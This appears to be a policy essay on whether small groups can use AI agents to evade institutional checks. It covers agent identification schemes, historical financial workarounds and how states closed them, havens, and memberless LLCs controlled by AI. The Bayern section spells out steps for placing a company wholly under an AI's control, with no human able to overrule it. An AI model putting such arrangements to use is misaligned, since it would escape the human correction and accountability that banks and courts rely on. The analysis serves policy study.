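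Amazon's loss to Perplexity was a preliminary ruling on hacking law, so Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. Retailers can also block agents with software, which doesn't require a statute. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, this way within two weeks of the ruling. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

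Amazon knew that Meta was behind Muse, so better proof of the agent's origin would not have been enough to get it access. Amazon may have real security concerns, since an agent with a customer's password can do a lot of damage. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and customers who shop through Meta's agent see fewer of Amazon's advertisements and recommendations.

Blocking agents that identify themselves could also give developers good reason not to label their agents, if unlabeled ones can pass for people. Know-your-agent checks keep out only the unidentified agents that a website can detect, and detection gets harder as agents learn to browse like people.

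### What identification does for small groups

The payment networks' schemes could help an honest small group get around some of the problems of having no track record. A two-person company would register its agent once, and every merchant that trusts the network could accept it without needing to know how many people the company employs. The group would still need a card or bank account, and a real person or a registered company to be accountable for the agent.

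Open schemes are easier to join but prove less. Anyone can publish a key at a web address that costs about $10 a year, so an attacker can give a thousand agents valid identities for about $10,000 a year. This is Douceur's problem again, because a signature shows that the same agent has come back but not that two agents have different owners. Merchants who need proof of separate owners will rely on an authority, such as a card network or an issuer of personhood credentials, or on a list of well-known agents that leaves out new ones.

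Per-person limits are the part of these schemes that would affect small groups most. World argues that because the number of agents can grow without end and the number of humans can't, it makes sense to limit what each person's agents may buy or request. Like arXiv's cap on papers, such limits would favor organizations with more people, at least if employees lend their allowances to their employer. Businesses that sell to other businesses would probably charge for extra requests instead of refusing them.

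Personhood credentials would limit a dishonest group more than an honest one, because the dishonest group could no longer pass for a thousand independent customers or voters without recruiting a thousand people. But a group that needs only one account could get it with one member's credential, which wouldn't reveal what the group plans to do. The credentials would therefore seriously hinder projects that depend on pretending to be many people, such as flooding a public consultation with comments, but would hardly affect most others.

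Even voluntary adoption can put pressure on people who refuse. Adler and colleagues point out that once trustworthy agents can easily prove who backs them, others will assume that an agent without proof has something to hide. A dissident with good reasons to avoid the system could then be mistaken for a fraudster.

This gives issuers considerable power. A government can deny credentials to its opponents, and a card network can cut off an agent at every merchant that relies on its approval. World depends partly on investors who buy its cryptocurrency, some of whom put in $52 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Altman also runs a company whose agents increase the demand for proof that somebody is human. These interests don't show that World is misusing its position, but a website that accepts only World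 ID gives one private organization a say in who can take part.

A few insiders who can add keys to an issuer's list could also create credentials for people who don't exist, which would let them pose as a crowd when outsiders no longer can. This would be hard to discover because the privacy that protects honest users also keeps outsiders from checking whether a credential belongs to a real person. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, open-source software and several competing issuers, perhaps under a global consortium like the one that coordinates internet addresses. Competition would let people leave an issuer they distrust, but a website that accepts many issuers would be exposed to carelessness or corruption at any of them.

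## How states closed earlier financial and corporate workarounds

It is too early to know whether small groups will find lasting ways round personhood credentials and checks on AI agents. People have been trying to get round banks, tax offices and company registers for longer. States eventually closed many of these workarounds, sometimes after decades, but a few lasted until the state changed its rules or gave up.

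### Forecasts that the state would lose

The engineer Timothy May predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he first handed out in 1988, that encryption would let people do business without ever learning each other's legal names, and that this would transform governments' ability to tax and regulate them. He expected another ten years of faster computers to make the change "essentially unstoppable".

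The internet activist John Perry Barlow went further in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), telling governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He was protesting an American law that threatened fines of $250,000 for indecent language online. The Supreme Court, part of the government he was rejecting, struck down the law's indecency provisions the next year.

In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) predicted that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent, and that a huge online economy would be operating tax-free by 2025. They also thought microprocessors would let smaller groups use violence effectively. The tax forecast has failed so far. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes averaged about a third of national income in the late 1990s and still did in 2023.

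In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue that a state seldom has to find every user, because it can put pressure on local intermediaries such as internet providers, search engines and card companies. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) reviews their examples. When a French court ordered Yahoo to keep Nazi memorabilia away from French users, Yahoo removed the auctions, partly because it had assets in France that the court could seize. A company on Sealand, an abandoned sea fort off the English coast, tried to store data beyond the reach of any government and failed, in part because other firms wouldn't cooperate with its customers.

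Goldsmith and Wu accept that skilled users can evade such controls, but argue that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius (2007), in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, objects that those who evade controls may be crucial to how the internet changes the balance of power. This matters for small groups because a control that stops nearly everyone may not stop five determined people.

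### How a workaround closes

In 1934 Switzerland made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs, and foreigners used this secrecy to hide taxable savings there for decades. The decisive scandal began in 2007, when Bradley Birkenfeld, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS, told American authorities how the bank had helped clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and later agreed to hand over details of more than 4,000 accounts.

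Congress then passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30 percent of many payments they receive from the United States. A bank that refused and received $100 million a year in American interest and dividends would lose $30 million of it, probably far more than it could earn from secret American accounts. The tax authorities no longer had to find each account holder themselves.

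Other governments copied the idea. In 2014 the OECD published a standard for exchanging account information automatically every year. The first countries began exchanging data in 2017, Switzerland followed in 2018, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

Throughout these crackdowns, money moved to other places. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied an earlier one, in which the G20 group of large economies pressed havens to sign treaties from 2009 on. After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11 percent. Little of that money went home. Most of it moved to havens that had signed fewer treaties, so the total in all havens hardly changed.

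Those treaties were weak because a government could only request information about a particular taxpayer it already suspected. Automatic exchange worked better. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two thirds in ten years. Some evasion is still possible because the OECD's standard doesn't cover property and the United States has not joined it. Johannesen and Zucman's result is therefore good evidence about what happens when only some havens cooperate, but it doesn't show that efforts to close workarounds always fail.

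### Anonymous shares and digital money

A bearer share belongs to whoever holds the paper certificate, so the issuing company may not know who owns it. The British Virgin Islands let offshore companies issue such shares from 1984. Under international pressure over money laundering, the territory later required approved custodians to hold the certificates and record the owners, and gave existing companies until the end of 2009 to comply. The Panama Papers, documents leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca in 2016, show that the firm responded by moving bearer-share clients to Panama. Panama's own custody rule took full effect at the end of 2015.

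The digital currency e-gold let people open accounts online and pay one another in units backed by gold. It began in 1996 and was widely used by about 2000. The Register (2008) reports that e-gold told police to send their legal demands to Bermuda, although it operated from Florida. In April 2007, a grand jury charged the company and its owners (US Department of Justice, *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting*, 2007). According to the indictment, employees had labeled some accounts in the company's database with entries such as "Scammer". The company and its owners pleaded guilty in July 2008 and promised to obey money transmission laws.

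By then e-gold had a replacement, a digital currency called Liberty Reserve. Arthur Budovsky built it after a New York court convicted him of running an unlicensed service that exchanged e-gold for ordinary money. UNODC's *US v Liberty Reserve et al* says he and his partners incorporated Liberty Reserve in Costa Rica in 2006. The *Liberty Reserve et al. Indictment* estimates that it handled 55 million transactions and laundered more than $6 billion. Budovsky later admitted to laundering more than $250 million.

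Costa Rica protected Liberty Reserve for seven years. In May 2013, Spanish police arrested its founder, Budovsky, American authorities shut the service down, and the Treasury moved to cut it off from American banks. Budovsky received a 20-year sentence, according to the US Department of Justice. Some customers moved to other digital currencies, including bitcoin, which police cannot stop by arresting a founder or closing a company.

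### Token sales and an organization without a legal owner

In 2017 hundreds of startups raised money by selling digital tokens to the public without registering the sales, as American law requires for investments. In July of that year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that many tokens counted as investments. The SEC won a major case in 2020, when a judge stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing tokens for which buyers had already paid $1.7 billion. Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion.

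Telegram was an easy target because it had a known owner and American investors. Other sellers excluded Americans or gave tokens away instead of selling them. The restrictions on token sales also proved less durable than those on bank secrecy. After a change of government, the SEC dropped several major cryptocurrency cases in 2025, so some of what it had restricted became possible again.

The founders of bZx, a service for trading with borrowed money, tried to avoid having a company that could be held responsible. In August 2021 they handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members vote with tokens on what its software should do. One founder had told members that the change would make the project "future-proof" against regulation.

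The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO itself in September 2022. It delivered the legal papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge treated the DAO as an association of its voting members, and also ordered the CFTC to deliver the papers to the founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court fined the DAO $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website closed.

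The judgment shows that a group can't escape a lawsuit just by not registering as a company. But a default judgment is a weak precedent, because nobody argued the other side. The court also couldn't delete the trading software from the blockchain, the shared record it ran on. Some jurisdictions now offer such groups a legal form of their own.

### Identity checks for British company directors

For years, anyone could register a British company without proving who its directors were. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) notes that the register included directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. British shell companies helped move at least $20 billion out of Russia between 2010 and 2014, in a scheme that journalists called the Russian Laundromat. Parliament passed the main reform in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine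 made dirty money in London an urgent political issue.

Since November 18, 2025, new UK company directors have had to verify their identity before taking up the post, and existing directors had to do so over the following year. Companies House, which keeps the register, reports in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that about 90 percent of live companies have complied. The checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, puts compliance at 88.1 percent on November 11, with another 11.4 percent of companies on a route toward compliance or enforcement. About 650,000 of the roughly 5.5 million companies on the register had not yet complied.

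These are measures of compliance, and honest companies have good reason to comply. The effect on crime is harder to see. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) found that applications to close companies reached 139,000 in the first four and a half months, about 27,000 (24 percent) more than a year earlier. Some of the owners may have been criminals who couldn't pass the check, and others may have been closing companies they no longer used.

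Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* identifies 33,675 companies with overdue annual filings and at least one director who did not appear to have verified their identity. Shareflo, which sells software for managing company records, suggests that many of these directors can't prove who they are. But a director can pass the identity check and receive a personal code well before the company's filing links that code to the register. A verified director who runs only one company and files late could therefore look the same as an invented person.

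Penalties have been small so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that its first three convictions, in September, brought fines of £80 to £307 before costs. Two directors had failed to verify their identities on time, and the third had let one of them continue as a director. None of the cases involved a false identity.

A criminal can still pay a real person to pass the identity check and act as a front, as fraudsters do with money mules. Companies House lists front directors and complicit agents among the common forms of abuse. Private agents had carried out about a fifth of identity checks by March 2026, and Companies House had suspended 74 of these agents. Spotlight on Corruption says the government has set no timetable for checking limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies. Criminals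 can also register companies elsewhere, including in the United States, which in 2025 exempted its own companies from reporting their owners.

### Ride-hailing firms that outlasted the rules

In the summer of 2012, the startups Lyft and SideCar began letting people in San Francisco drive passengers in their own cars, without the licences that taxi and limousine drivers needed. California's transport regulator ordered them to stop, then fined Lyft, SideCar and Uber $20,000 each in November. The firms kept operating, and in September 2013 the regulator created a new kind of licence for them that required insurance, background checks and vehicle inspections. Most other states later adopted similar rules.

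The firms were easy to find, with offices, bank accounts and apps that Apple and Google could have removed from their stores. But enforcing the old rules would have angered passengers who liked cheaper rides. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the number of Uber's cars in 2015, the company added an app feature showing customers the long waits they could expect, and the city dropped the plan. New York imposed a limit in 2018, after the service had become an established part of the city's transport.

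Secrecy also helped. In 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who might be trying to catch its drivers and show them cars that weren't there.

Uber lost in other places. After taxi drivers blocked roads in protest, France arrested two Uber executives in June 2015, and within days the company suspended its service that used unlicensed drivers. Uber's technology was the same in Paris and San Francisco, so the different outcomes were due to politics.

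A small group would also find it hard to repeat Uber's success. Uber raised about $250 million from investors a month before California changed its rules, so a $20,000 fine was trivial. A group of five could start the same way, but it would need a lot of money or very loyal customers to survive years of fines and lawsuits.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, hides the source of cryptocurrency. Many users deposit the same fixed amount in a shared pool. Each can later withdraw that amount to a new address by submitting a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change the central programs, which then ran on the Ethereum blockchain without an operator.

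In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion counts all the money that had passed through the service, including lawful users' money. Intermediaries acted quickly. GitHub removed the code, and the company behind a popular digital dollar froze funds at the listed addresses. Use of the service fell sharply, but the programs kept running.

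Six users sued, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and that programs nobody can own, control or change are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

States could not stop the programs, but they could prosecute the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges. Prosecutions like these can make publishing similar software dangerous for any developer the state can identify.

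### Dates, delays and the conditions for closure

The starting dates in the table are approximate, because few workarounds have a clear first day of wide use.

| Workaround | Wide use from | Outcome | Delay | What leaked or remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss bank secrecy on foreigners' tax | 1934 or earlier | Closed 2018, with automatic exchange | At least 84 years | Property; accounts in the United States |
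| Bearer shares in the British Virgin Islands | 1984 | Closed end of 2009 | 25 years | Clients moved to Panama |
| e-gold | About 2000 | Closed July 2008 | 8 years | Liberty Reserve and other currencies |
| Liberty Reserve | 2006 | Closed May 2013 | 7 years | Other digital currencies |
| Unverified directors of British companies | About 2010 | Closing since November 2025 | 15 years | Front directors; limited partnerships |
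| Unregistered token sales in the United States | 2017 | Largely closed 2020, partly reopened 2025 | 3 years | Sales abroad; free distributions |
| Ooki DAO | August 2021 | Judgment June 2023 | Under 2 years | The software; other DAOs |
| Ride-hailing with unlicensed drivers in California | 2012 | Legalized September 2013 | 1 year | The practice became lawful |
| Tornado Cash | 2019 | Sanctioned August 2022, lifted March 2025 | Sanctions after 3 years | The software never stopped |

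States usually won when they had a chokepoint, meaning a person or company they could punish and the workaround couldn't do without. The United States could punish UBS because the bank needed access to American markets, and Liberty Reserve depended on Budovsky. Tornado Cash had no such chokepoint once its developers gave up control. Having a chokepoint was not enough, though, since California had several for ride-hailing and chose not to use them to shut the firms down.

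Support from users explains much of the difference. Millions of voters took cheap rides, while few would defend secret Swiss accounts or a currency that prosecutors linked to credit card fraud. Token buyers fall in between. They had little influence in 2018, but by the 2024 election the cryptocurrency industry was one of the largest corporate donors in American politics.

States are more likely to close a workaround when it harms someone powerful. Tax evasion hurts treasuries, which can write laws to protect themselves. San Francisco taxi drivers, some of whom had paid the city $250,000 for a permit, had less influence. But even the US Treasury lost in court over its sanctions on Tornado Cash. These conditions are a rough, untested guide, because they come from only nine cases, chosen partly for being well known.

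Kerr also considers how much compliance a law needs to work, which the three conditions leave out. Copyright law can work despite a lot of illegal copying as long as enough people pay, but other laws fail if even a few people evade them.

### Whether AI on private hardware is different

The workarounds that states closed are a good guide to how states can limit what AI does through other people's systems. An AI-run shop needs a payment account, a web host and customers, much as e-gold's users needed someone to exchange their balances for dollars. A state can regulate the payment provider or the web host without knowing which AI model the shop uses.

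These earlier financial and corporate cases are a poor guide to work that stays on the owner's computer. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can plan a business or search a program for flaws without anyone's permission. Running the model privately also leaves no public record, whereas even Tornado Cash left one of every deposit for investigators to study.

Encryption is a closer precedent. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. US export rules then treated strong encryption as a weapon, and prosecutors investigated him for three years because copies had gone abroad. They dropped the case in 1996, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000, partly because companies needed encryption for online commerce. May was right that the state couldn't halt encryption, but he was wrong to expect private messages to produce an economy beyond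 taxation, because people still needed employers, landlords and banks.

AI needs more hardware than PGP did. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. States could require companies that sell powerful chips, or data centers that rent them out, to check their customers. This would limit who could run the largest models, but it would not affect chips already sold, and it would become less effective as smaller models became more capable.

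Whether the remaining chokepoints are enough depends on what the group wants to do. If banks stop 90 percent of illegal AI-run businesses, the state has probably succeeded, but if 1,000 groups were willing to use private models for a catastrophic attack, stopping 99 percent would still leave ten. Some attacks need materials that a supplier can refuse to sell, such as made-to-order DNA, but an attack on a computer network may need only an internet connection. Goldsmith said in an interview with Ross that viruses and password theft are hard for any institution to stop worldwide.

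### Why closed cases are easier to find

Kerr mainly criticizes Goldsmith and Wu for giving no general account of when law succeeds or fails online. He also suggests that they picked examples in which the law was likely to succeed, and he lists nine others in which it was failing. For instance, federal prosecutors charged only about a hundred people a year with hacking, and Americans were spending about $6 billion a year on some 2,000 gambling sites although every state banned online gambling.

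The gambling example also shows that whether a workaround seems to have succeeded depends on when it is judged. In 2005, a researcher would have counted online gambling as a surviving workaround. In October 2006 Congress barred payment firms from handling illegal online bets, and in 2011 prosecutors forced the largest poker sites out of the American market, so in 2012 the researcher would have counted it as closed. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, many states legalized online sports betting, and in 2022 the researcher would have counted online gambling as a success.

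The table has a similar weakness, so the faster closures among its newer cases don't establish that states are getting quicker. A workaround that began in 2021 could be among the closed cases by late 2026 only if it closed within about five years, while one that began in 1984 could have taken four decades. The average delay for closed cases would also be too short, because it leaves out workarounds that are still open.

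Undetected workarounds are missing from the historical record, which can make states look more successful than they were. Suppose that small groups have found 100 workarounds, of which states closed 40 and 60 still work. If researchers hear about 90 percent of the closed ones, because of the arrests and court records, but only 30 percent of those that still work, they will know of 36 closed and 18 open. States would seem to have closed two thirds of the workarounds, when they had closed only 40 percent.

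The bias is probably worst for small groups. Uber and UBS were too large to escape attention, but five people who use a false company for modest sums and harm nobody powerful may never cause a scandal that leads to a new rule.

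## Permissive jurisdictions for AI-run and decentralized entities

A group that wants to avoid a strict state's rules can openly register a company in a haven, a jurisdiction that permits what others restrict, and sell to customers elsewhere. Savers did much the same when they moved deposits from one tax haven to another. For a company run by an AI agent, the attraction is that a haven might not require a responsible human, whom banks and courts elsewhere usually look for. But a haven mainly gives the company legal existence. Its customers, banks and servers are mostly in other countries, whose governments have their own ways of acting against it.

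### A company with no human members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that American law already allows a company with nobody in it. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are its members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. In Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, the method has four steps:

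1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system to the company.
4. The founder resigns.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue. A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But the model law lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change, and this rule isn't among them, so Bayern concludes that the founder could use the agreement to override it.

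Only one state would need to permit AI-run or decentralized companies, because under the internal affairs doctrine, other states let the place of registration decide how a company is organized internally.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the rest of a statute, and that New York law allows an LLC to survive temporarily without members in some situations. This shows that an LLC can lawfully lack members for a time, but not that it can do so permanently.

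Bayern also describes methods that don't depend on this argument. Two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. The company would have human members, but they could not overrule the software. Operating agreements are private, so a court might never learn of the arrangement.

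These methods have a drawback for a small group that wants power. A founder who resigns gives up the right to the profits and the ability to correct the AI. Resigning also offers little protection. Bayern points out that an LLC does not shield people from liability for their own negligence, which could include releasing a dangerous system. Most groups would do better to remain members and let the AI do the work.

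### Competition for registration fees

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts that software can control a company and argues that governments could hardly stop it. Governments earn fees by registering companies, and Delaware gets a third of its revenue this way, according to the Cato Institute's *Delaware vs Elon Musk Corporate Law Showdown*. Companies prefer places with few restrictions, so if one state banned AI-controlled companies, founders would register in another.

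Existing companies could move too. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies transfer their registration in and out by at least one method. The other two, China and Japan, allowed none. Delaware lets a foreign company exist under Delaware law and its home country's law at once, so it can leave quickly if that country turns hostile.

LoPucki also thought the United States was unlikely to make companies disclose their real owners, and cited a forecast that gave one such bill a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law in 2021, but the 2025 exemption for American companies lends some support to LoPucki's view.

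Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, disputes that states are racing to loosen their rules. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont created special LLCs for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) like Ooki, which typically run on blockchain programs called smart contracts. Blaszczyk finds these forms stricter than an ordinary LLC. This is a fair objection to the idea of a new race, but it does little to reassure anyone who shares LoPucki's fears, because Blaszczyk attributes this to the ordinary LLC already having almost no restrictions left to remove.

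The place of registration controls only part of what a company does. Oxford Law Blogs' *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2023) explains that, on one theory, the doctrine must cover relatively few matters, or the registering state could frustrate other states' regulation of their own territory. LoPucki acknowledges that a state can seize a foreign company's local assets or set conditions for doing business there, but says states seldom use these powers to regulate how foreign companies are organized. States might use them more if AI-run companies caused serious harm.

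An experiment that LoPucki describes also suggests that registering a company anonymously is easier than opening a bank account for it. The political scientist Jason Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company and a bank account for a fictitious consulting business. Seventeen would form the company without independent confirmation of his identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. Sharman published these results in 2011, and banks' rules have tightened since.

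### What havens ask for today

The Cayman Islands' foundation company is the closest of the forms below to Bayern's memberless LLC, because the law expressly allows it to have no members as long as somebody supervises its directors.

| Form | Who runs it | Must a human be named? |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC (2021) | Members, with smart contracts | Not publicly as a member, since a member can be another company; the registered agent needs a human contact |
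| Wyoming nonprofit DAO association (2024) | At least 100 members, who can delegate decisions to software | No public list of members |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC (2022) | Members or software | Yes, privately, if anyone holds 25 percent or more of the votes |
| Cayman Islands foundation company (2017) | Directors | Yes, to the authorities; if nobody owns or controls it, a senior manager |

A registered agent is a local person or firm that accepts legal papers for a company. Because the agent has a business to protect, the state has someone to question even when the company's members are anonymous.

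Wyoming also requires a DAO LLC's smart contracts to be changeable, which limits its use as a refuge because software like Tornado Cash would not qualify. Before the law passed, metalex and Abualy argued in *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* that it misunderstood how company law and contract law relate to smart contracts. The nonprofit association suits some DAOs better, but it cannot pay out profits to its members and must have at least 100 of them, so a group of five would have to recruit 95 more.

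Legislators designed all these forms for groups of people or for foundations, not for an AI acting alone. Tennessee addressed the legal status of AI directly in 2026, but with a ban.

### States that bar legal personhood for AI

Four American states have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* (2026) finds that legislators in twelve states have introduced such bans or related bills since 2022. Their motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable for harm.

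Other bills have moved slowly. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), and it was still advancing in April (JD Supra, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). But Oklahoma isn't among the four states, and most of its AI bills stalled that session (Eger, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order for states*, 2026). Ohio also has a bill, but Trau expected no AI rules there before the legislature's December deadline (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

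These bans may have little effect on Bayern's method, which makes the company, not the AI, a legal person. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of corporations and other business entities the state already recognized. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further by barring an AI from owning property or holding corporate office. Even so, a founder could argue that the company owns the property and that the AI holds no office, since the operating agreement merely adopts the AI's decisions.

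Utah and Tennessee both ban AI personhood but offer a special legal form for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

### HavenCo and Próspera

The company HavenCo tried to store data out of governments' reach on Sealand, a sea fort that its occupants claimed was an independent state. From 2000, it was willing to host almost anything except child sexual abuse material, spam and hacking tools.

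HavenCo failed without a police raid. It attracted only about ten customers, mostly online casinos, which could already get licences from Caribbean governments and use better internet connections. HavenCo's own connections ran through other countries, and Britain had extended its territorial waters past the Sealand fort in 1987. One founder left in 2002 after falling out with the family that ruled Sealand, and the family took over the business. Because the founders had escaped ordinary courts, they had nobody to appeal to when the family turned against them. HavenCo was offline by 2008.

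Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, had a much stronger legal basis. A 2013 law let private investors run special zones with their own taxes, courts and business rules, and Próspera let companies register online and choose among foreign countries' regulations. Honduras's Congress repealed the law in 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional from the start, which threatened even the rights investors acquired before the repeal.

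Próspera's developer says that treaties guarantee its position for 50 years. It has sought up to $10.8 billion from Honduras in international arbitration, about a third of the country's 2022 GDP. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected the argument that the claim should be dismissed because the company had not first gone to Honduran courts. Próspera was still operating at the end of 2025, and the party that had created the zones returned to the presidency in January 2026. The party's return may help Próspera politically, but a president can't overturn the Honduran court's ruling.

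The size of the claim also shows that a developer with wealthy backers can make it expensive for the host country to close a zone. Five people whose company is registered there could do little about a closure except move the registration.

### From registration to the first foreign customer

Suppose two founders use a Wyoming LLC for an AI agent that checks customs paperwork, then resign as members. The company's first foreign customer is a furniture maker in Germany.

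Germany can't prevent the registration. It may also have to recognize the company, because according to LoPucki a 1954 treaty probably gives American companies the right to be recognized there. The founders' first serious obstacle is opening a bank account. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify an individual who controls each new company customer, and no individual controls this one. One founder could return as manager, but the authorities would then have somebody to question and, if necessary, prosecute.

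The company could try to do without its own bank account by accepting card payments through a payment firm. But that firm also checks who is behind a business, and a card network can cut off a seller in every country at once. Registering the agent with a network, as know-your-agent schemes require, would also link it to an accountable person or company.

The agent also needs somewhere to run. Germany can order a cloud host on its territory to shut the agent down, and it can ask the American government for help with hosts in the United States. The founders could switch to a host in another country, which would slow the service, or run the agent on their own computers, which would give them more equipment to maintain.

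If the company offers a phone app, Apple and Google can remove it from their stores. In February 2025 Apple took down apps in the European Union whose developers had not supplied the contact details that EU law requires of traders. A website would avoid the app stores but not the EU's rules on market access, which generally require a firm that files customs declarations for others to be established in the EU. The agent could check the furniture maker's forms from Wyoming, but it would need a European presence or partner to submit them.

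As a last resort, Germany or the EU could blacklist the company by making payments to it illegal. The furniture maker would then probably stop using it, wherever the company was registered and whatever software it ran on. Governments would probably reserve this measure for serious crimes or threats to security, since it is a severe response to a dispute over paperwork.

A company could satisfy many of these checks by naming a responsible founder. It would then be an ordinary business with an AI doing most of the work, and its founders would gain little from having registered it without members. A permissive jurisdiction is most useful to people who cannot or will not give their names, but banks try hardest to exclude those people.

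### A business that could avoid the checks

Bayern describes software that stores backup files or performs calculations for customers who pay in bitcoin, and rents its computing power with bitcoin too. It would need no bank, card network, app store or import licence, and could use hosts that don't ask for names. It wouldn't need to register as a company, although without registering it would have trouble enforcing a contract. A blacklist could still scare away customers, as it did with Tornado Cash, but might not stop the software from running.

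Such a business would have a smaller market. If one potential customer in fifty were willing to pay an anonymous supplier in cryptocurrency, a service that could otherwise earn $10 million a year would earn $200,000. That could support a few people, but large companies usually want an invoice, a contract and a supplier they can sue if their files are lost.

Financial software can grow much larger, because its customers already hold cryptocurrency. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes decentralized finance, which includes lending and trading without banks, as perhaps the most successful use of DAOs. Blaszczyk reports that in October 2023 more than 19,000 DAOs held over $17 billion in total, an average of about $900,000 each. The largest were worth billions, so a typical DAO had far less than the average.

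These figures probably overstate what an AI-run business could reach, because people founded and promoted these organizations, and much of their wealth was in tokens whose price could collapse if they tried to sell them all. But the largest DAOs show that a small group can control a great deal of money without a conventional company. Balietti and colleagues warn that voting tokens are often concentrated and few holders vote, which can leave a handful of people in control. Such a group could use cryptocurrency to pay programmers and buy computing, but it would still need an exchange and a bank to lease a warehouse or pay most suppliers.

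## The delay between the spread of a capability and the response to it

A business registered in a haven can keep trading until a bank, web host or government acts against it, which may take months or years. Institutions are also slow to react to advances in AI, and how much small groups can gain from this delay depends on two lags. The diffusion lag is the time from when a capability first appears in a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) until a small group can run something equally good with nobody supervising. The response lag is the time institutions need to adapt.

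### How preparation shortens a window

If a capability reaches small groups before institutions have adapted, the groups have a window in which to exploit it. Its length is

window = s + R − D

Here D is the diffusion lag, R is the response lag, and s is how long institutions wait before they start to respond. If the result is zero or less, there is no window.

Suppose a capability reaches small groups six months after it appears in a frontier model, and banks need nine months to adapt. Banks are exposed for three months if they start adapting when the frontier model appears, but for nine months if they wait until criminals are using the capability.

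In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can learn from those models what criminals will soon be able to do. Defenders could use the time to train power grid operators, build security tools with the best models and plan how to recover from an attack.

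Toner prefers this to trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading. Reproducing a given level of capability gets much cheaper every year, so a permanent ban would mean watching more and more people. But she supports short delays, since they lengthen the buffer. Testing models earlier for dangerous abilities also helps, because defenders can start sooner.

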